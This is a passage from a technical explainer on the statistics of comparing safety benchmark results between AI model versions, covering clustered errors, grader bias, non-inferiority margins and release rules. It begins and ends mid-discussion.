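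These ratios apply to a single model's score. Pairing removes part of the correlation, since a passage that is equally hard for both models adds nothing to the difference between them. The remaining correlation arises when one version tends to do better than the other on a given cluster. It could be strong on a safety benchmark if the successor's training targeted some of its templates.

Adding prompts from the same templates improves precision much less than adding templates. With G templates, the variance of the average can't fall below ρσ²/G, however many prompts each template produces. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) measured this effect using 100 maths templates with 20 problems from each. The 2,000 problems estimated a model's accuracy about as precisely as 213 templates with one problem each would, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. Halving the standard error would take roughly 400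 templates.

The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few clusters. With ten equal clusters, Miller's formula and the usual critical value of 1.96 give an actual size of about 10%, even if the cluster averages are normally distributed. Multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) and using a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom corrects this. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) does both in a study of a small model that trains on problems it wrote. The exam has 889 items but only 25 templates. In the third round of training, the gain in accuracy was significant in only one of four parallel lineages once the intervals allowed for clustering.

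An alternative is to resample whole clusters (the cluster bootstrap), which can lead to a different conclusion when there are few clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) analysed 840 trials from only 20 items. In its test of whether post-training changed how prompt framing affected refusals, the p-value was 0.050 with the normal approximation and 0.062 with the cluster bootstrap.

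### When every request meets every template

A benchmark that puts 40 requests into each of 25 templates has overlapping clusters, because two prompts are related if they share either a request or a template. Two-way clustering combines three variance estimates:

V = V_request + V_template − V_prompt

V_request is the estimate clustered by request, and V_template is the estimate clustered by template. Both include V_prompt, the ordinary estimate, so the formula subtracts it once.

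Suppose requests and templates each account for 10% of the variance of the differentials. An ordinary paired test on the 1,000 prompts then has an actual size of about 47%. Clustering only by request reduces it to 19%, and only by template to 11%. Two-way clustering brings it close to 5%, though having only 25 templates adds noise.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, warns against confusing two-way clustering with clustering by the intersection of the two dimensions. On a benchmark with one prompt for each combination of request and template, clustering by the intersection puts every prompt in its own cluster, so it doesn't correct for correlation between prompts. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) proves that the two-way estimate is valid in large samples even when the clusters differ. It also shows that adding an unnecessary dimension does no harm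 in the limit.

Researchers have begun to use two-way clustering in studies of language models. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, a model answered up to 116 survey questions for each of up to 2,700 fictional biographies. With standard errors clustered by both question and biography, the large effects of a biography's ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

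Whether to cluster by template depends on which attacks the claim covers. Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, which is whatever was sampled to build the benchmark. If a developer wants to know about attacks like these 25, the templates are a sample, and the variation between them belongs in the standard error. If only these 25 attacks matter, the developer can treat the templates as fixed and cluster by request alone.

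A mixed model can replace the clustered formula, but it needs a random effect for each combination of version and cluster. Mandujano Reyes recommends random effects for the cluster and for the question within it. On 1,497 questions from 14 subjects, a mixed model with only the subject effect gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two language models. Adding the question effect lowered it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 of a paired test. However, both effects are the same for every language model, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from another. The paired differences are correlated when some clusters are relatively easier for one version, and capturing this requires the version-by-cluster effect. Without it, the mixed model treats the differences as independent, as an ordinary paired test does.

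Some measures, such as the F1 score, are not averages of losses. The F1 score combines the share of real cases that a classifier finds with the share of the cases it flags that are real. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) derives clustered standard errors for the difference between two fixed models on such measures. In its simulations, methods that ignored the clusters underestimated the variability, while the clustered intervals had close to the intended coverage.

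### Several answers to one prompt

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Developers can collect K answers per prompt from each version to average out this randomness. Let V_x be the variance between prompts of the true expected differential, and V_ε the average variance between repeated differentials on one prompt. With n independent prompts,

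Var(d̄) = (V_x + V_ε/K)/n

More answers reduce only the second term. If the developer instead treats all nK differentials as independent, the formula gives (V_x + V_ε)/(nK), which is too small by the factor

1 + (K − 1) · V_x/(V_x + V_ε)

The design effect applies here too, with the prompt as the cluster, K as the cluster size, and ρ as the share of the variance between prompts.

In the jailbreak data of Chang and colleagues, the spreads imply a ρ of about 0.14 for two models from separate pretraining runs. Counting 20 answers per prompt as 20 observations would give a nominal 5% test an actual size of about 30%, even for a claim about those two models only. For two models that share a pretraining run, ρ is about 0.01 and the actual size would be about 8%. Pooling answers this way is harmless only if the versions have the same expected loss on every prompt, a much stronger condition than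 equal average loss.

Averaging the K answers within each prompt before testing avoids the problem. The test then has n observations, and the sample variance of the averages includes the right amount of both variance components. *SameFact* (2026), a study of how models respond to the same safety facts in different settings, nests repeated answers within matched pairs and resamples the pairs. It also resamples its 43 template families, because pairs built from the same template are related. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, likewise treats repeated answers as a cluster. It cites Miller's factor of three as the effect of repeated sampling, but Miller measured that factor on different questions about the same passage.

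The term V_x belongs in the standard error only if the claim extends beyond the prompts in the benchmark. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between prompts "data noise" and the variation between answers to the same prompt "prediction noise". A developer who cares only about a fixed list of prompts can ignore data noise. Wang argues that most users of a benchmark care about the ability it is meant to measure, and objects to published error bars that come only from repeated runs on the same prompts.

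Wang measured data noise and prediction noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models, mostly on coding and maths, and found that prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. In a coding experiment where both models started from the same checkpoint, it was about a sixth. Averaging many answers per problem reduces prediction noise, so it can add a lot of power. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the gap between two models at 50% accuracy must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. If the developer also averages many answers per problem in the paired comparison, 2 to 4 points are enough.

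With one answer per question, the total variance of the paired difference was close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. Wang explains this with a model in which the chance of success varies between questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, so that it is near 0 or 1 for most questions. The rule would give a developer a quick estimate of the standard error before running a comparison. But all the benchmarks measure correctness and the analysis doesn't account for clusters of related questions, so the rule may not hold for refusals on templated prompts.

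### How often refusals flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured the randomness of safety decisions directly. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model always takes the most likely one. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose five responses did not all get the same label.

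| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 9.9% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 12.6% | 18.4% |

Some of the label changes occur because there are three labels rather than two. Across all 20 responses per request, 24.9% of requests changed label on average. With pass/fail scoring, 17.8% did if partial compliance counted as a failure, and 11.4% if it counted as a pass. The label changes at temperature zero come from rounding differences in the hardware and from the grader.

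Random flips in a model's responses do not distort the size of a paired test that uses one answer per version. They create extra discordant items in both directions, and the standard error grows with them, so the test loses power. Larsen concludes that one response per request is not enough to assess safety reliably, which is a fair warning about individual requests. At temperature 1.0, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of its five responses 90.3% of the time, against 98.7% at temperature zero.

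Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise, because that changes the model that the developer is testing. In one of his examples, success rates on the questions are spread evenly between a third and 1, with an average of 67%. At temperature zero, the model always succeeds on questions where its rate was above one half and always fails on the rest, which raises the average to 75%. The variance between questions, which repeated answers can't reduce, also becomes about five times as large. A developer should therefore test at the temperature that users will get.

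### A grader that errs differently on the two versions

Repeated answers do not remove errors by the grader. Let α be a version's true failure rate. The grader flags a share TPR of the real failures (the true positive rate) and a share FPR of the harmless answers (the false positive rate). The expected measured failure rate is then

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show for attack success rates. If TPR and FPR are the same for both versions, equal true rates produce equal expected scores. The null hypothesis survives, and the grader's errors only reduce power, because they shrink a real difference by the factor TPR − FPR.

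If the grader's error rates differ between the two systems, the test can reject equality of the true failure rates when they are equal. This can happen even if the grader is equally accurate overall on both systems. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half of the time and the grader is right on 80% of each system's answers, but the expected measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The grader must therefore flag 76% of the first system's failures and 16% of its harmless answers, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

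Small differences in the grader's false positive rate between versions matter most when failures are rare. Suppose both versions truly fail 30 of 1,000 prompts, 20 of them shared. The grader catches every failure but also flags 1% of the predecessor's harmless answers and 2% of the successor's. The expected gap in measured failure rates is then 0.97 percentage points. About 49 prompts are discordant, which gives a standard error of 0.7 points, so a nominal 5% test rejects about 28% of the time. With 10,000 such prompts, it rejects 99% of the time. As with variation between training runs, adding prompts makes the test more likely to detect a difference the developer isn't trying to measure, in this case the difference in the grader's false positive rates.

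Grader error rates do differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two graders often marked one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake on other models. Random inconsistency can also vary by model. Larsen's grader gave different grades to identical responses in 0.44% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. A successor that writes longer answers, or refuses in a new style, could also change a grader's error rates.

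Using several graders reduces only the errors specific to one grader. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates the noise in a benchmark score into components, including one for each combination of tested system and grader. Adding graders reduces this component, but adding prompts does not. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Averaging over prompts, rewordings and repeated answers reduces the noise from each, but the effect of the scoring method remains until the developer tries other methods. No amount of averaging removes a bias that all the graders share, such as a preference for long answers.

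### Why agreement with people is not enough

Researchers usually justify an AI grader by showing that it agrees with human raters on a sample. Arawjo simulated graders with various biases and found that even high agreement can leave many false positives. On pass/fail data, stronger agreement lowered the false positive rate. But with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, tests at a nominal 5% still rejected a true null hypothesis about 37% of the time. On five-point scales, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to the nominal level only above 0.99.

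This is probably because agreement mostly reflects how well the grader separates good answers from bad ones. A small shift in favour of one version hardly changes agreement. As the grader's random errors shrink, agreement rises, but the standard error also falls, so the same shift is statistically significant more often.

Arawjo also gives an example with real data from 860 student essays on four topics. Trained human raters found no significant difference in essay quality between topics (p = 0.47). With six AI graders averaged together, the p-value was 0.0002, although their kappa with the human scores on a random sample was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

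### Correcting the grader with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to remove the grader's bias. The AI grader scores both versions on all N prompts. The developer then draws N_lab of these prompts at random, and people grade both versions' answers to them. Write g for the differential according to the grader and h for the one according to people. The corrected estimate is

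λ · (average of g over all N prompts) + (average of h − λg over the N_lab labelled prompts)

The first term adds the grader's bias and the second subtracts it, so the bias cancels on average. The method estimates the weight λ, which lies between 0 and 1, from the data. If the grader is useless, λ is near 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

The standard error has to include the uncertainty of the correction. If the developer subtracts the estimated bias but treats all N scores as exact, the test still rejects too often. When the standard error included this uncertainty, the corrected tests stayed close to their nominal size in Arawjo's simulations, although for pass/fail data he validated only t-tests. When he redrew the human-labelled essays 300 times, the corrected test found a difference between topics in 5.0% of the draws.

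The correction gives up much of the apparent sample size. The number of human labels that would give the same precision without a grader is about

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the human and AI differentials, not the correlation within clusters. If humans label 100 of 1,000 prompts and ρ² = 0.4, the effective number of human labels is 156. Unlimited AI-graded prompts would raise it only to 167. Arawjo considers an AI grader worthwhile from about ρ² = 0.4 and not worth using below 0.2.

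This is a severe limit for safety benchmarks with few failures. In the 1,000-prompt example, 3.2% of the prompts were discordant, so a random sample of 100 would include about three discordant prompts. With an effective sample of 156, the successor's failure rate would have to rise by about 2.8 percentage points for the change to be significant, compared with 1.1 points if all 1,000 grades were correct. The normal approximation is also doubtful with so few discordant prompts in the labelled sample.

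The labelled prompts have to be a random sample, and people have to grade both versions' answers to each one. Checking only the answers that the grader flagged would save work, but it would reveal only false alarms and none of the missed failures. The developer also has to tune the grader on other prompts, because otherwise it will look more accurate on the labelled prompts than it is elsewhere. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels. If the grader agrees with all of them, the method treats it as perfect, so he suggests adding a few artificial disagreements in both directions.

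Arawjo's software cannot yet apply the correction to repeated answers, and the formula for the effective number assumes independent prompts. On a benchmark with related prompts, random outputs and an AI grader, a developer could first average the scores of repeated answers, have people label whole clusters chosen at random, and compute a clustered standard error for the corrected estimate. The number of labelled clusters would limit the precision, however many answers people had graded.

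## Does a non-significant difference show that the new version is no worse?

A non-significant difference does not show that the new version is no worse. The data are compatible with no change, but if the evaluation was small or noisy, they may be just as compatible with a serious deterioration. A developer who wants to claim "no worse" has to say how much deterioration would be acceptable and then use a non-inferiority test to show that any true deterioration is smaller than that.

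### What a test of equality controls

A test of equality limits how often safe models raise false alarms, but it doesn't limit how often developers release a worse successor because the difference was not significant. How often that happens depends on the test's power, which depends on the number of prompts and the noise in the scores.

In the extreme case of a benchmark with five prompts, the exact McNemar test can never reject at the 5% level, so every successor passes, even one that fails all five prompts its predecessor handled correctly. Treating a non-significant result as permission to release therefore gives developers a reason to test on fewer prompts.

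*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which a model's true score has fallen by 0.20 and the largest acceptable fall is 0.05. The developer blocks the release only if the measured fall is significantly larger than 0.05 in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With a standard error of 0.10, the developer releases the model 56% of the time. The same calculation gives 9% if the standard error is half as large and 81% if it is twice as large, so a noisier evaluation is easier to pass.

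### Reversing the burden of proof

Let δ again be the successor's expected loss minus the predecessor's, and let Δ be the margin, the largest deterioration that the developer declared acceptable before seeing the data. The hypotheses are

Null: δ ≥ Δ (the successor is worse by at least the margin)

Alternative: δ < Δ

The developer computes a one-sided 95% upper bound for the true change,

U = d̄ + 1.645 × SE

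and declares the successor non-inferior only if U is below Δ. Noise raises U, so a small evaluation now counts against the successor.

The null hypothesis is that δ is at least the margin Δ, and a false approval is most likely when δ equals Δ. The test then approves the successor only if d̄ is more than 1.645 standard errors below δ, which happens 5% of the time. This maximum rate is the nominal size. If δ is one standard error above the margin, the rate falls to 0.4%. Hong and colleagues define the test in the same way for two fixed models on one data set, and use a clustered standard error when observations are related.

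In the 1,000-prompt example, the failure rate rises by 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.56. The upper bound on the increase is 1.2 + 1.645 × 0.56, or about 2.1 points, so the successor does not meet a non-inferiority margin of 1 point or even 2. Yet the exact McNemar test found no significant difference in the same data (p = 0.0501). OpenAI's "comparable" result on extremism, probably based on 53 prompts with three new failures, is compatible with a much larger increase. Bonett and Price's method for small counts puts the upper bound at about 12 points.

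The next table compares the two tests when the margin is 1 point and the loss differential has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. It covers two successors, one truly 2 points worse than its predecessor and one exactly as safe. A successor passes the two-sided equality test if the difference is not significant, and it passes the non-inferiority test if U is below the margin.

| Prompts | Worse successor passes equality test | Worse successor passes non-inferiority test | Equally safe successor passes equality test | Equally safe successor passes non-inferiority test |
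|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 65% | 0.7% | 95% | 20% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.3% | 95% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 0.1% | 95% | 47% |
| 4,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 95% | 94% |

The worse successor almost never passes the non-inferiority test, but with 1,000 prompts, more than half of the successors that are just as safe as the old version also fail, so failing is not evidence that a successor is less safe.

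### Where the test approves too often

The normal approximation is more dangerous here than in a test of equality. If no verdicts differ between the versions, the usual standard error is zero, U is zero, and the successor meets any margin. Suppose the successor fails 1% of prompts that its predecessor passes and fixes none, so that δ is exactly at a 1-point margin. With 100 prompts, there is a 37% chance that no verdicts differ, and the successor then always meets the margin. With no differing verdicts, an exact calculation needs at least 299 prompts to support a 1-point margin.

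Related prompts also cause false approvals in a non-inferiority test, because they make the ordinary standard error too small. In a test of equality, the same mistake causes false alarms. With clusters of 13 prompts and a correlation of 0.2 within clusters, the ordinary formula gives the non-inferiority test an actual size of 19% at the margin. Random variation between training runs has the same effects if the claim is about procedures. When that variation adds a standard deviation of 1 point to the true difference and the standard error is 0.56 points, the non-inferiority test's actual size is 21%, and it approaches 50% as the developer adds prompts.

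### How many prompts a margin requires

If the two versions are equally safe, the number of prompts needed for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × s² / Δ²

where s is the standard deviation of the loss differential and 0.842 is the normal value that 80% of draws fall below. With s = 0.3 and a margin of 1 point, this gives about 5,600 prompts. With pass/fail grading and equal failure rates, s² is simply the share of discordant prompts, so s = 0.3 means that 9% of the verdicts differ.

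| Margin | 3.2% discordant | 9% discordant | 16% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 7,900 | 22,300 | 39,600 |
| 1 point | 2,000 | 5,600 | 9,900 |
| 2 points | 500 | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| 5 points | 80 | 220 | 400 |

The smallest of these numbers are rough because they imply only a few discordant items. The number of prompts needed also depends on the true difference. If the successor is really half a point worse, only half of the 1-point margin is left, and the number needed rises from 5,600 to 22,300. If it is half a point better, about 2,500 prompts are enough.

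A one-sided test of equality also needs 5,600 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point deterioration, because measuring such a small change precisely takes a large sample with either test. But a developer can run a test of equality on too few prompts to measure the change precisely and still report a reassuring result.

### Release rules in simulation

An average can hide a decline for one group of users, so Zhang and colleagues require a new model to hold its score on every slice, a part of the evaluation that the developer defines in advance, such as one language or one type of harm. They simulated an update that raises the average score by 0.08 on most slices but lowers it by 0.022 on one, just over the largest tolerated fall of 0.02. Each slice has 512 items, and each item's score moves up or down by 0.2. The table shows how often this harmful update passed each of four release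 rules in 20,000 trials.

| Release rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed fall is within the tolerance on every slice | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No slice shows a significant fall beyond the tolerance | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Every slice passes an exact non-inferiority test at 5% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| The same, with 5% divided by the number of slices | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

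The rule that blocks a release only when harm is detected gets worse with more slices because it divides the 5% significance level by the number of slices. This correction is right for avoiding false alarms, but it means the developer needs stronger evidence to block a release. The non-inferiority rule's error rate stays below 5% because the update is slightly past the tolerance and because exact tests on counts are conservative.

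The 99.7% figure is for a harm that barely exceeds the tolerance, which hardly any test could detect with 512 items. If the bad slice fell by 0.05 instead, the detected-harm rule would release the update only about 4% of the time with one slice, but still about a third of the time with 32. The rule is also more lenient than an ordinary test of equality, which tests for any fall, not just one beyond 0.02. With the same correction for 32 slices, a one-sided equality test would release the original update about 68% of the time.

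### Requiring every slice to pass

Each slice can be tested at the 5% level, with no correction for multiple testing, because the developer releases the model only if it passes every test. Testing many hypotheses usually requires a stricter level, since each test adds another chance of a false positive. Here, an unacceptable update is unacceptable on at least one slice, and it passes the test on that slice at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass on the other slices as well can't raise its chance of release. This reasoning, known as an intersection-union test, holds however strongly the slices are correlated.

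This argument covers one update chosen in advance. A developer who tries several candidates and releases any that passes needs a correction. The guarantee also applies only to the joint decision, so a developer who publishes 32 upper bounds and wants all of them to be right at once needs higher ones.

Requiring an update to pass on every slice reduces power, because an unlucky result on any one slice can block a safe update. Zhang and colleagues also simulated an update that raises the score by 0.01 on all slices. The next table shows how often this update passed the exact non-inferiority rule.

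| Items per slice | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 512 | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The argument shows that dividing the level by the number of slices is unnecessary, and doing so would have reduced the 23.9% to zero. Correlation between slices raises the release rate. When all 32 slices shared the same underlying random draws, as might roughly happen if they were translations of the same prompts, the rate at 512 items rose to 95.7%.

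Zhang and colleagues then tried the procedure on real but tiny neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each digit was a slice, with a tolerance of 3 percentage points. They continued training an existing network, searched for good blends of the old and new parameters, and submitted one blend per run to the release test. The extra training covered only the digits 0 to 4 in five runs and all ten digits in five others. Training on all ten raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. The blends were also slightly more accurate than the old network on average, but none of the ten passed the test.

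Even a perfect candidate would have failed the release test. The test had only 35 to 37 examples of each digit and used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a bound that is valid for any scores within a known range. With 36 examples, the bound lies 41 points from the observed change, so a candidate would have had to improve by about 38 points on every digit to pass. The old network was already more than 90% accurate, so an improvement that large was impossible.

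For a candidate whose observed accuracy is unchanged, Hoeffding's bound requires about 6,658 examples per digit to meet the 3-point tolerance. The normal formula requires only about 150 if 5% of the verdicts differ, because it takes into account that most differentials are zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tests designed for paired classifications may do better. But 36 examples are too few for a small margin whichever test is used, because a candidate with the same verdicts as the old network on all 36 could still be as much as 8 points worse.

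### Who sets the margin?

Drug regulators have the most experience with margins. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) distinguishes two. M1 is the full effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo, estimated from past trials. A new drug that is worse by less than M1 still has some effect. M2 is smaller and reflects a clinical judgement about how much of the benefit patients must keep. The trial's sponsor has to fix the margin in advance, and the usual test is one-sided at 2.5%, stricter than the 5% used above. At that level, the upper bound in the 1,000-prompt example is 2.3 points, and the number of prompts needed rises from 5,600 to about 7,100.

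M1 is a poor guide for AI safety. Its nearest equivalent would be the effect of safety training. Suppose a model without such training fails 60% of the prompts and the predecessor fails 3%. M1 would be 57 percentage points, and a successor that kept half of the effect could fail 31.5% of the prompts. The FDA's rule is for testing whether a new drug works at all, and the guidance explicitly excludes tests of a drug's safety.

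The European Medicines Agency (EMA) draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which was open for comment until May 2026, includes safety. The aim there is to rule out an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. This is closer to what an AI developer needs, but someone still has to decide how large an increase is unacceptable. The EMA's earlier guideline on margins required the margin to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds and said that no single rule could cover every situation.

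For a benchmark, the justification for a margin has to begin with the baseline failure rate and the harm from failures. A 1-point margin allows a failure rate of 3% to rise by a third, but a rate of 0.1% to become eleven times as high. Zhang and colleagues advise choosing tolerances for their meaning in the application, not to fit the uncertainty of a model that the developer hopes to release. Otherwise a developer with a small benchmark could choose a wide margin, which would bring back the main defect of the equality test.

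A model can also be called "non-inferior" when it is demonstrably worse. The FDA illustrates this with a trial in which the whole confidence interval favours the old drug but stays within the margin. The same would happen on a benchmark of 100,000 prompts if the failure rate rose by 0.5 points and s were 0.3. The rise would be highly significant, but its upper bound of 0.66 points would be within a 1-point margin. A developer should therefore report the estimate and the upper bound along with the test result.

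Small losses can add up over a series of releases. If twelve successive versions were each 0.9 points worse than the last, the failure rate would rise from 3% to 13.8%, even though every step is within a 1-point margin. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing each release with a fixed reference model or limiting the total deterioration across releases. Their guarantee covers only a single release.

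### When a weak benchmark makes two models look alike

A trial has assay sensitivity if it can detect a difference between treatments where one exists. The EMA calls this critical in non-inferiority trials, because a careless or insensitive trial makes two drugs look more similar than they are, which increases the chance of wrongly concluding that one is no worse than the other. The same weakness does not create false successes in a trial meant to show that one drug is better.

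Suppose a grader misses 30% of the real failures of both versions and raises no false alarms. In a test of equality, these errors only reduce power. But they inflate the size of a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin, because a true 1-point rise in the failure rate appears as 0.7 points, which is inside the margin. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the actual size is about 18% instead of 5% with 5,600 prompts, and 72% with 50,000. If the developer knows the grader's error rates, reducing the margin to 0.7 points brings the size back to 5%.

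Adding easy prompts that both versions pass also shrinks the change in the failure rate, though it leaves McNemar's p-value unchanged. If the developer adds 1,200 such prompts to the 1,000-prompt example, the upper bound falls from 2.1 points to just under 1, and the successor meets the margin without any change in its behaviour. Because a margin is meaningful only for a particular set of prompts, the developer has to fix both together.

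Drug researchers can check assay sensitivity by adding a placebo group, but this is often unethical when an effective treatment exists. AI developers can avoid this problem by running a third model, known to be less safe, on the same prompts and seeing whether the benchmark detects the difference. A model that is worse by about the margin would be a more informative check than one without any safety training, which almost any benchmark could distinguish.

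### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU Code of Practice

A claim of "no worse" already has consequences under European regulation. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, which covers the most advanced models, lets a developer do less testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this claim separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

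To qualify, the reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 or have been through a full risk assessment, reported to the EU's AI Office, that found its risks acceptable. The developer must also know enough about the model's design and behaviour and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

For the new model, the Code asks for three kinds of evidence:

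- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- On light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, all its scores are lower than or equal to those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures could be expected to raise the risk materially, and nothing else suggests that it has risen.

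If a model qualifies for a given risk, the developer does not have to obtain an independent external evaluation of that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer also does not have to update its safety report every six months. The report must explain how both models meet the criteria.

The benchmarks in this test measure what a model can do, so a lower score counts as safer. The test therefore differs from a comparison of refusal rates, and a clearly more capable successor would normally not qualify. Since the provision compares single model versions, the relevant hypothesis is about two trained models, not their training procedures.

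The Code specifies no test, confidence level, sample size or numerical margin. Some allowance for error is necessary, because a model exactly as capable as the reference would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring no higher on all of ten independent benchmarks. But "within a negligible margin of error" could mean either that any non-significant increase is acceptable, which would make it easier to qualify with a small benchmark, or that the error itself must be negligible. The Code's instruction to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin" supports the second, stricter reading. On that reading, greater uncertainty makes it harder to qualify for the exemption, just as it makes it harder to pass a non-inferiority test.

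*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how a company might adopt the provision. The fictional company promises lighter evaluations and less external testing for qualifying models, but continues to watch for unexpected capabilities. The framework's benchmark criterion repeats the Code's phrase about a negligible margin of error and, like the Code, gives no number. A company could make this wording testable by naming a margin for each benchmark in advance and requiring the upper bound on the capability increase to be below that margin. It would not need to correct for the number of benchmarks, because the model has to pass on every one.

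## What happens to the error rate when many versions and benchmarks are tested?

A release process can produce a wrong result far more than 5% of the time even if every test in it holds its nominal size. The nominal size applies to one comparison chosen in advance, but developers test many categories, pick from many candidates, reuse prompts and release one version after another. Safety can also decline over a series of releases even if every test result is correct.

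### Many categories at once

Suppose a developer compares two equally safe versions in 12 categories of harm, using independent tests that each have an actual size of 5%. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. For the eight categories in OpenAI's May 2026 card, the same calculation gives 34%. The exact McNemar test usually has an actual size below 5%. If it were 2% in each category, the chance across those eight would be 15%.

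Running several tests raises the chance of at least one false positive, but by less when the tests share models and questions. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally accurate models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of the simulations, compared with 26% for six independent tests. On real answers from six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, but only three did after correcting for the number of tests.

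Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 12 categories, each needs a p-value of 0.0042 or less to be flagged. Holm's correction gives the same protection and sometimes flags more categories. The developer sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 5%/12, the next with 5%/11, the next with 5%/10 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. If the three smallest are 0.0030, 0.0044 and 0.0200, Holm's correction flags two categories and Bonferroni's flags one.

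To see why Holm's method works, suppose k of the 12 categories have not changed. When the developer first flags one of them by mistake, all k are still on the list, so the threshold at that step is at most 5%/k. The chance that any of their k p-values is that small is at most k × 5%/k, or 5%.

Both corrections make a real deterioration harder to detect, and more so with each benchmark the developer adds. If an ordinary test detects a deterioration 80% of the time, Bonferroni's correction for 12 categories lowers this to 47%. In a category with few failures, the exact McNemar test then reaches significance only with at least nine discordant items, all against the successor, instead of six.

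A developer can avoid much of this loss by leaving the first round of tests uncorrected and retesting any flagged category on new prompts. Suppose the second test uses as many prompts as the first and counts only a significant change in the same direction. The retest then confirms 2.5% of false alarms, so the chance of a confirmed false alarm anywhere in the 12 categories is about 1.5%. Both tests detect the deterioration in the example 64% of the time. When nothing has changed, the retests add about 5% to the total number of prompts.

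### Choosing among candidates

Developers often have several candidates for release, such as copies of a model saved at different points in training. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer who tests them all and releases any that passes. Every candidate's true score was 0.0205 below the old version's, just over the largest tolerated fall of 0.02. The developer tested each one for non-inferiority at the 5% level with 2,048 observations. With 100 candidates, the developer released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

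The individual tests worked correctly. A rate of 97.5% implies that each candidate passed only about 3.6% of the time. At that rate, five candidates would lead to a harmful release 17% of the time, and 20 candidates 52% of the time.

The simulation drew each candidate's scores independently. This overstates the risk for candidates from one training run, because they tend to fail on the same prompts. If 100 candidates were exactly at the margin and their results had a correlation of 0.9, at least one would pass a nominal 5% test and be released about 19% of the time.

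A developer can test the candidates in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level instead of a share of it, and stop at the first failure. Every candidate that passed is eligible for release. An unacceptable candidate can be eligible only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The developer can choose the order using scores on separate development prompts. If the order is poor, the first candidate may fail, and the developer then has to keep the old version even if the second would have passed.

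A developer can also search freely on the development prompts, choose one candidate and test it once on fresh prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a failure ends the attempt. Repairing the candidate and testing it again on the same prompts would restart the search.

*BRIDGE* (2026) describes a rule for developers who have no new data. They split their existing labels, using one part to choose an update and another to judge it. They accept the update only if a lower bound on the gain exceeds a preset minimum.

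### When test results steer the next version

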